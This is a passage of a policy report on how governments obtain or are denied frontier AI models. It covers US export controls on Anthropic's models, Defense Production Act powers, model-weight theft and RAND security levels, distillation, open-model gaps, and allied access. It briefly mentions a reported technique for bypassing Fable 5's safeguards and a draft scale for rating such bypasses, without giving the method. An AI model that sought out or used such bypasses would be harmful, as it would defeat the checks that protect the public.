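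On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The public regained access to Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, on 1 July. Knowing who would use Mythos 5 seems to have reassured officials more than Fable 5's filters did.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, thought highly of safeguards that another part of the department had treated as a reason to suspend the model.

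The department lifted the controls on 30 June in return for promises from Anthropic. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the company agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of either model, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back. Anthropic also said it would give government partners more early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with computing power for tests.

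### Choosing the other users

Ten days before the suspension, the executive order had set up a milder, voluntary system. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners who get a covered model early, and that part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May. He postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

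The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the final version as "voluntary in form" but as building significant institutions. The Fable 5 suspension then made refusing to take part look riskier. The Commerce Department did not need authority from the order because it already had export control powers.

OpenAI faced this pressure next. In late June, at the administration's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, and said wider access would follow within weeks. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks, and few companies would have wanted to risk the consequences of refusing.

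Choosing who gets early access gives officials influence over competition as well as security. A bank that gets a strong model a month before its rivals can fix its systems sooner, and a security company can sell what it produces with the model. The order says that early access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it doesn't explain how officials should choose between two qualified companies or require them to publish the list of companies they choose.

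More talks followed over the summer. On 5 August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was discussing secret safety measures with developers, and that lawmakers had attacked its "ad-hoc" approach. While the measures stay secret, other companies can't tell whether they include new conditions on access.

In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. OpenAI supports federal testing, possibly through CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast.

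### Is the head start worth the risk?

OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability itself, and Anthropic vouched for the safeguards it had built for Fable 5. Both companies had a commercial interest in releasing their models. A public body that gets early access to test a model can check such claims while there is still time to delay the release.

Early testing only helps if the people who test a model and the people who can stop its release agree on what counts as a serious failure. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch but suspended the model three days after. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are now drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses. It would score how much a method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's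 evidence, Amazon's bypass method would score low on the first criterion.

The danger of exclusive access is greatest at the NSA, although its knowledge of real attacks also makes it a good tester. If it kept a flaw secret to spy on a foreign ministry, American hospitals using the same software would stay exposed to anyone else who found it. The NSA would lose some of its advantage in spying once other trusted partners got the model and started finding the same flaws. But a spy who had already broken into a network could stay there after the software's maker fixed the flaw. The government's files could also become a target, since the Congressional Research Service warns that they would bring together sensitive details of models and cyber threats.

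Thirty days may be too short to test a frontier model's safeguards properly, since people keep finding new ways around them long after launch. A longer review would give testers a better chance of finding a dangerous weakness, but it would also give the NSA more time, while it has sole use of the model, to collect software flaws that nobody else knows about. Even thirty days is a long time for this, because the model can search day and night.

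## Can a state get a frontier model without the developer's consent?

A developer that refuses a government customer may only be able to delay that government's access. The developer's own government could order it to supply the model, or take the company over. A foreign government could steal the weights, or benefit when its companies train their models on a closed model's outputs. Any government can also download an open-weight model, though it will usually be weaker.

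### Ordering a company to supply its model

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, with steel mills and tank factories in mind. It lets the president require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. If the army urgently needed more of Claude's computing capacity, for example, Anthropic's business customers might have to wait. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government regularly uses this power, including for software, and its legality is well established.

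The president also has broader powers. He can require a company to accept an order it doesn't want, and he can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, called this wording "the sort ... executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. It has seldom used the power otherwise, so courts have had few chances to decide how far it goes.

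When Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, it was unclear whether he wanted Claude on new contract terms or a retrained Claude that refused less. The difference matters because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers products that a company doesn't already make. The Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, think it does. Baker thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly, and it didn't. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine supports his view, since it makes courts reluctant to find vast powers in ambiguous statutes. The Commerce Department's rules also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

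If the Pentagon demanded only new terms, it could argue that Claude without a usage policy is the same product because the weights are the same. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells, and that nobody can buy Claude without them. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government. Anthropic also weakened its argument by relaxing its terms for the Pentagon earlier, for instance to allow offensive cyber operations. That makes the terms look more negotiable than a part of the product would be, though Anthropic had never sold Claude without any limits.

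A retrained Claude would look much more like a new product. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on a vaguer law, so the Pentagon would have a stronger case. But Anthropic could also object on free speech grounds. If training a model involves editorial choices, forced retraining would make the company express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has protected some choices about how algorithms select content, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

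An order to retrain a model would also be hard to enforce well. The Pentagon would depend on the engineers it was coercing, and it might struggle to tell whether a poor result came from their reluctance or from the difficulty of the work.

The government has never used the Defense Production Act "to compel a company to produce a product that it's deemed unsafe", or to dictate a company's terms of service, according to an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) considered the Pentagon's threat to use the Act against Anthropic probably the most expansive act of AI regulation the US government had ever attempted. President Biden had used a different part of the Act to make developers report on their training and safety tests, and Republicans called even that overreach.

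A company that defies a formal order risks criminal penalties. Bullock therefore expects that Anthropic would have complied under protest and asked a court to block the order, which a judge can sometimes do within days. The threat alone may be enough to make a more timid company comply, without the government having to defend its reading of the law. Anthropic did not give in, and by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply chain designation, according to Lawfare. The threat later hurt the Pentagon in court, where Judge Lin, like Amodei, said the threat was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, MeriTalk reports.

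The Trump administration has since used the Act for other purposes. In June it invoked a section that lets munitions makers coordinate through voluntary agreements (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*), and in October it authorised financial support for oil production and refining (Akin, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act*, 2026). Grabow complains that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for economic intervention (*The Defense Production Act*, 2026). But he mostly objects to subsidies, and a long record of paying companies under the Act is weak support for a power to redesign their products.

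The power to issue such orders could soon lapse. A stopgap spending law took effect in September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026), and the draft text moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). In late October, Congress still had to decide what to do about the many authorities that expire on 11 December (Legal 500, *Beyond The Midterms*, 2026). If Congress renews the Act, it could settle the argument by stating whether such orders can require a company to make something new.

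### Taking over the company

Under a Defense Production Act order, the shareholders keep the company and the government gets only what it ordered. Nationalisation would give the government the company, including the weights, the training code and the power to decide what to build next. The government could then remove the usage policy, the model's refusals and the filters without asking anyone.

The US president would almost certainly need a new law to take a frontier model without the developer's consent. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

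The Constitution would also require the government to pay just compensation for the property it took. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 (Grogan 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*), about a quarter of the record $1.5 trillion defence budget the administration wants. Even then, the researchers could resign, and the government would own the current model and a company that might no longer be able to build a better one.

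### Stealing the weights

The US government has little reason to steal a model from an American company, because it can pay or order the company to supply it. Theft matters more as a way for a rival's armed forces to get a model that the developer would never sell them.

Stealing a model's weights avoids most of the cost of building the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need computing hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture, its structure before training. RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US military, considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights. No usage policy or filter outside the model would apply to the stolen copy,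 and the developer could not see how it was used. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

For a study of how to secure model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. RAND identified 38 kinds of attack on weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND also defined five security levels, based on which attackers each should stop.

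| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in most of their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

A company at level 3 could keep its weights from a criminal gang and still lose them to a foreign intelligence agency. Even level 5 doesn't guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation by attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what the public knows. The standard came out in May 2026, so developers have only recently had a detailed version of what level 5 requires.

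It is hard to tell how close any company is to the top level, because developers' actual security levels are not public, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the research group FAR.AI. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach the top level, which suggests he thinks the leading developers are not there yet. He also warns that AI will make less well-resourced attackers more dangerous, so a company could fall behind even if it keeps all its defences in place.

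The Pentagon may not know much more than the public about how its AI suppliers protect model weights. Two senators introduced a bill on 29 September 2026 that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they prevent the theft of weights and to recertify that information at least every 90 days. The suppliers would also have 72 hours to report an acute risk to national security, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

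Stolen weights also become outdated as the developer trains better models, so the thief has to steal again or learn to build one. The methods for building a model may be easier to steal than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them, whereas a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which gives a security team a better chance of noticing someone copying them out. A rival that learned the developer's training methods as well as stealing its weights might not need to steal the next model.

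### Training a model on another model's answers

A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. When they do it with a competitor's model, they get an imperfect copy of some of its abilities without obtaining its weights.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained on its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing the same with Claude on a large scale. Both accusers compete with these companies and have an interest in tighter controls on them, but they can see how people use their own services, which outsiders can't. It is much harder to know how much the copying helped. Chinese developers have capable researchers, and a model that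 learned partly from Claude might have been nearly as good without it.

Neither company accused the Chinese army. But all three Chinese companies have released open-weight models, so any army that downloads them can use whatever they learned from Claude or ChatGPT.

A developer can prohibit copying its model in its terms of use and close the accounts of customers it catches. Staged release probably helps more, because a foreign company will find it hard to copy a model that only a few hundred vetted organisations can use. Once the model is on general sale, the developer has to distinguish customers who are copying it from those who simply ask a lot of questions.

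### Downloading an open-weight model

A state needs nobody's permission to use a model with open weights, and Grogan argues that this makes open models the best choice for a government that wants control. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, noted that large models often run in commercial data centres, where a legal request might get a model taken down. Such a request wouldn't work against an army that runs the model in its own data centre.

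The best-known military case involves Meta's Llama. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the project unauthorised but had no way to stop it. The researchers' paper describes the tool but doesn't show that any military unit used it. Reuters later found that Chinese military procurement notices mentioned DeepSeek's models. The notices are better evidence of demand, because an armed force that names a model in a tender presumably intends to use it.

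Days after the ChatBIT report, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors. Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, then announced Defense Llama, a version for tasks such as planning operations. The announcement came from the seller, so it too is weak evidence of how soldiers used the model. Reflection, one of the companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, also plans to release open-weight models.

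The strongest open models are Chinese, which is a problem for the Pentagon but not for China's army, because a developer can hide behaviour in a model and testers may not find it. An American commander might reasonably refuse to use a Chinese model for anything sensitive, even on a network with no outside connection. Hugging Face, however, used one to defend itself in July.

### How much does withholding a closed model deny a state?

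Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch also estimates that the top score rises by about 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, a state that has to use an open model should be about five points behind.

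But Epoch AI also measured the gap in points directly and got eight, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two results differ because the lag in months counts from when a closed model first reached the open model's score, while the gap in points compares the open model with the best closed model available now, which may be only a week old.

An open model that trails closed models by only a few months can still score well below the best of them. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. That was almost two points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the model it had supposedly caught up with, which had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) on the day of its release and 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) three days later. The scores are rough (Epoch's uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5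 Pro overlap), but *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found the same pattern on another index, where the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier but was nine points behind Claude Fable 5.

The better estimate of what a state loses on the day a developer turns it away is eight points. If open models improve by 14 to 15 points a year, they will gain those eight points in six to seven months. Closed models will also have improved by then, so the state will have the ability it was refused but will still be behind.

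A government that avoids Chinese models would be further behind. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open model from August 2025, scored 140.8, almost 19 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. At the same rate of progress, that is a lag of about 15 months.

An average over many benchmarks can also hide large differences between abilities. Epoch's page *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for two abilities.

| What was measured | Date of the estimate | How far open models trailed |
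|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | 3 months, about 7 points |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The October 2025 figure is from Epoch AI's earlier estimate, and the September and October 2026 figures are from its *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute gives a wider range of four to seven months for cyber tasks, so a state that wants a model for hacking might lose almost twice as much time as the general average suggests.

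The general figure of four months may be too low, because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. Private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is.

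Even a good estimate of how many months open models trail closed ones may not show whether an open model does a task slightly worse or cannot do it at all. When the American and British testing institutes compared models on Chrome flaws in July, the open model Kimi K3 never managed the attacks that the best closed models carried out about half the time. An intelligence agency that wanted that ability would have gained little from Kimi K3. On an easier task, an open model may already be good enough. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, which no American developer could have prevented by refusing a customer. The model worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

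Withholding a closed model barely hinders an army that wants help with logistics or paperwork, since last winter's open model would probably do. It hinders a spy agency more if the newest model can find software flaws that no open model can. Software makers can fix many of those flaws in six months if they have the stronger model themselves.

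## How do other countries govern state access?

The Pentagon buys from American developers. Most other governments have no frontier developer at home, so they depend on foreign companies and on the governments that regulate those companies.

| | Where the state gets its models | Main limits on military and intelligence use | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU members | Mostly American developers; France also has Mistral | National law, human rights law and some EU data protection law, but not the AI Act | American suppliers and Washington |
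| United Kingdom | Mostly American developers | Surveillance law and the defence ministry's own policy | American suppliers and Washington |
| China | Chinese companies and institutes | Domestic rules, few of them public | No foreign model supplier, though Washington restricts chips |
| Israel | American cloud companies, plus models its army builds | The military's own rules and suppliers' terms | American suppliers and Washington |

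### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, excludes AI systems that are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. Lawmakers justified it on the grounds that national security is the sole responsibility of member states and that international law is a better place for rules on lethal force, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*.

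The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army buys a facial recognition system for the gates of its bases, the Act doesn't apply. The Act would start to apply if the local police borrowed the system to look for a burglar, and the police would have to make sure that it complied. A company that markets the product to both the army and the police from the start must also comply, though the army can still use it for defence outside the Act.

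The EU AI Act's military exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, whose developers have separate duties under the Act. A developer that sells a model across the EU presumably still has those duties when an army is one of its customers, but they concern the model itself and don't limit what the army does with it.

EU data protection law can still apply to national security work that the AI Act excludes. It has its own national security exemption, but Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) explains that the EU's Court of Justice reads that exemption narrowly. In 2020 the court held that it covers only what the state does by itself, so data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights can apply when an intelligence agency analyses records that a phone company collected. Vogiatzoglou thinks the AI Act's broader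 exclusion conflicts with this case law and that the court might narrow it. That seems less certain, because the 2020 case concerned an older privacy law and the drafters of the AI Act plainly meant the exclusion to cover private contractors.

The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security either. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces it, has sometimes let people challenge secret surveillance laws without proving that anyone had watched them. The American dentist whose phone records an agency bought would have a better chance there than in a US court.

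These laws do much less to regulate weapons. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Tech Policy Press that the exemption leaves military AI "largely outside regulation".

### The United Kingdom

The British government has signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The OpenAI memorandum, from July 2025, is not legally binding. It lists defence and security among the areas where the government might use the company's models. Binding terms are in individual contracts, which are mostly not public. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence agreed a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military planning and targeting.

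British policy on weapons is close to the Pentagon's. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but does not specify how much involvement is appropriate. The ministry also wrote JSP 936, a 2024 directive on how staff should apply its ethical principles when they build or buy AI, and it can revise both documents.

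British law is stricter than American law about bulk data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency generally needs a warrant approved by a judicial commissioner to keep and examine a large dataset mostly about people of no interest to it. A British agency that bought location records for 50,000 phones would probably need that approval, whereas an American agency can use such records without a judge's approval. Parliament loosened the rules in 2024 for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, but it would be hard to put a month of someone's movements in that category.

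Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but it relies on developers to cooperate because it has no legal power to demand a model or block a launch. The US order of June 2026 barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models presumably covered the institute's British testers.

### China

China's military buys mainly from Chinese suppliers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards that the military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups won many of them, but so did universities and private companies, including some young ones. The study covers every kind of AI, not just language models, and the most secret contracts don't appear in public notices, so the records are better evidence of who supplies the military than of what its AI can do. Later procurement notices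 name DeepSeek's open-weight models.

Chinese companies have little legal ground for refusing the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. No good public evidence shows how often agencies have used it on AI developers. DeepSeek's licence for some of its early models banned military use "in any way", but the company released later models under a standard open licence without the ban.

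American law can also compel suppliers, as the threat to use the Defense Production Act showed. But Anthropic was able to publish its objections, sue the Pentagon and win in one court, while no Chinese developer is known to have tried anything similar.

China's official position on military AI is cautious. In a 2021 paper, China called for weapons to stay under human control and opposed using AI to seek absolute military advantage. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But when China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in 2022, it defined them so narrowly that the ban might cover almost nothing. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once launched, and few armies would want such a weapon.

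These statements are hard to check against practice. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assess how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI, but they leave out military uses, which they call an important part of the subject.

### Israel and Microsoft

Israel's armed forces rent much of their computing from American companies. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen steeply since the war in Gaza began. Unit 8200, the military's surveillance agency, has trained its own language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, according to the Guardian.

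In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In May the company had said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

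Microsoft opened a second review with outside lawyers. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. They did not look at the unit's files, because the company had promised customers that their content was private. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft could establish from its records what the customer had rented, but not what was in the recordings or whether anyone had used them to choose a target.

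Microsoft then disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions for one unit but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the archive out of the Netherlands, within days of the August report, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

Unlike Anthropic on the Pentagon's classified networks, Microsoft controlled the servers, so it could act on a breach the same day it learned of it. But journalists found the breach, which Microsoft's own first review had missed.

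Israel reportedly protected itself against this in its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus. The contract bars the companies from restricting how the government uses their services, even if a use breaks their standard terms, according to an investigation by the same three outlets. If that is right, Israel has broader permission than the Pentagon would have had under the "any lawful use" clause it wanted from Anthropic.

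### Allies need two permissions

A European agency that wants to use Mythos, Anthropic's strongest cyber model, needs approval from Anthropic and, in practice, from the US government. The European Commission spent weeks asking for access after Anthropic released the model to selected companies in April 2026, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also wanted access because Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks rely on, The Next Web reported. Anthropic said it needed US government clearance before it could give foreign governments access. The US government had reportedly blocked some of Anthropic's earlier attempts to add users, according to Quartz.

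OpenAI was more forthcoming. It offered the Commission its own cyber model and began contacting member states, according to IAPP.

Around the start of June, Anthropic agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, though the two sides still had to settle the terms, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Reports conflict on whether ENISA had begun using Mythos before the Commerce Department's order of 12 June. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The order also left Australia's security agencies without access, although Australia and Britain both belong to the Five Eyes, the United States' closest intelligence alliance.

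When the department lifted the controls, Anthropic resumed a plan to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. In July the Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos and was using GPT-5.5-Cyber instead, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has since argued that Five Eyes partners should get priority access (HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*).

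Allies would lose a fairly concrete benefit if their access to frontier models were cut off. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a November report by ENISA and the EU institutions' own cyber team on the use of several frontier models to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent as genuine. That figure doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed, and OpenAI chose to publicise it. Still, defenders who get so few false alarms from a model would notice losing it.

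Software on the customer's own computers is harder to withdraw. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir's European business, said in October 2026 that neither his company nor the US government could switch off the version of Maven that NATO's military command uses. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) reports that Germany and France have nonetheless declined Maven for their own forces because they worry about depending on an American supplier. Mosley may well be right about NATO's copy, but his company sells Maven, and a supplier can still withhold updates.

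### US export rules in late 2026

The United States no longer has an export category specifically for model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule also sorted countries into tiers, with eighteen close allies at the top. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule, including the category for weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

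The rule that replaced it covers chips, so it does not affect a ministry in Warsaw that uses Claude over the internet. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that it knows will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

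But Washington can still cut off that ministry's access. The June order rested on general export powers from a 2018 law, which are still in force. The Commerce Department used them when it wrote to Anthropic saying it needed a licence. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this stretched the usual legal view, under which a foreigner who uses software on an American server is not receiving an export. Because Anthropic complied, the legal question remains open.

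Allies, especially those in the middle tier, disliked the Biden rule, but they could read it and plan around it. The June order, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, had no published criteria.

### What a national model costs

After the June order, French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the EU's leading developer, which already had an agreement to supply the French armed forces. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States for decades.

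The comparison explains the motive well but understates the cost. A navigation satellite works for years, while a frontier model can lose its lead in months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, depending on the period measured. Meanwhile, better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months.

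If a model costs $400 million to train today (an invented but realistic figure), a country could match it in two years with an eighth of the computing, worth about $50 million at today's prices. By then, a new frontier model would cost between $2.3 billion and $4.9 billion if the trend in training costs held, which it may not, because power and capital are getting scarce. Almost any rich country could afford to build the old model, but very few could afford the new one, and they would have to pay again for its successor.

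Even countries that spend heavily on AI depend on others. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but still relies on American chips and has accepted limits on working with China. The EU plans to build "gigafactories" with about 100,000 imported chips each, far fewer than the roughly 550,000 already in SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most states take the cheaper option of running open-weight or licensed models on domestic computers. They estimate that this would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus a few million for each model adapted to a national language or special task. They also advise governments to keep their own copies of open weights, since Washington has considered restricting Chinese ones. These models would keep a ministry's paperwork and much routine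 cyber defence going during another disruption like June's. They would not replace Mythos, because the best open model did much worse than closed ones on the hardest attacks in July's tests. Allies would still need Washington to promise them access to that level of capability, and they have little reason to trust a promise it can withdraw by letter.

### What states have agreed on military AI

International agreements so far are about how armed forces use AI. The United States launched a political declaration in 2023 under which states should test military AI, follow international law and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed by 159 votes to 2 that international law applies to military AI. Support seems to have faded since. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only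 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a new set of principles, and the United States and China did not. None of these texts is legally binding or deals with access, so a state could follow every one of them and still cut off an ally that relied on a model or force a developer to hand one over.

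## Do lobbying and procurement decide who gets unrestricted AI?

If governments pay for permissive terms and companies want the money, commercial pressure might wear down every developer's limits. Here, "unrestricted" means that the contract contains none of the developer's own bans, even if the model still refuses some requests. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments prefer suppliers that set few limits on how they use a model.
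2. Contracts reward those suppliers, and penalties deter the others from holding out.
3. Companies lobby for the contracts and for the rules that govern them.
4. So the least restrictive terms prevail.

Critics of the industry tend to defend parts of this view. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, complains in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that corporations are "buying their way into the room and rewriting the rules". Tech Oversight (2026), another campaign group, thinks the industry wants to "buy the referees". Both are writing about regulation in general, not the terms of military contracts. Metz reports a comment closer to the point about penalties in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said the Pentagon seemed to want to destroy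 Anthropic's "entire business".

Alex Jacquez, who advised President Biden, doubts that the industry's money is so powerful. He predicts in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* that members of Congress will fear voters more than pro-AI spending. The Pentagon has a different objection. It holds that the law should set the limits, rather than a supplier.

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, so there is little doubt about what it wants. The rest of the argument is less certain.

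### Would some supplier always agree?

A government needs only one developer with a good enough model to drop its limits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies could supply a model and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing a certain term. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, so the government has about a 67 percent chance of finding a willing supplier, even though any one company would probably refuse.

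That figure changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that the government gets its term |
|---|---|
| Five equally good suppliers decide independently | 67% |
| Only two of the five have a good enough model | 36% |
| The government already uses one of the five and, if it refuses, would switch to a willing rival only half the time | 44% |
| All five adopt the same position, which is refusal 80 percent of the time | 20% |
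| The government punishes the first company if it refuses, and the other four then refuse with probability 0.5 | 95% |

In February 2026 a senior official admitted that other developers trailed Anthropic in specialised government work, so the Pentagon had no equally good alternative. Replacing Claude took it more than seven months. A government with less money or fewer suppliers might have accepted Anthropic's two bans.

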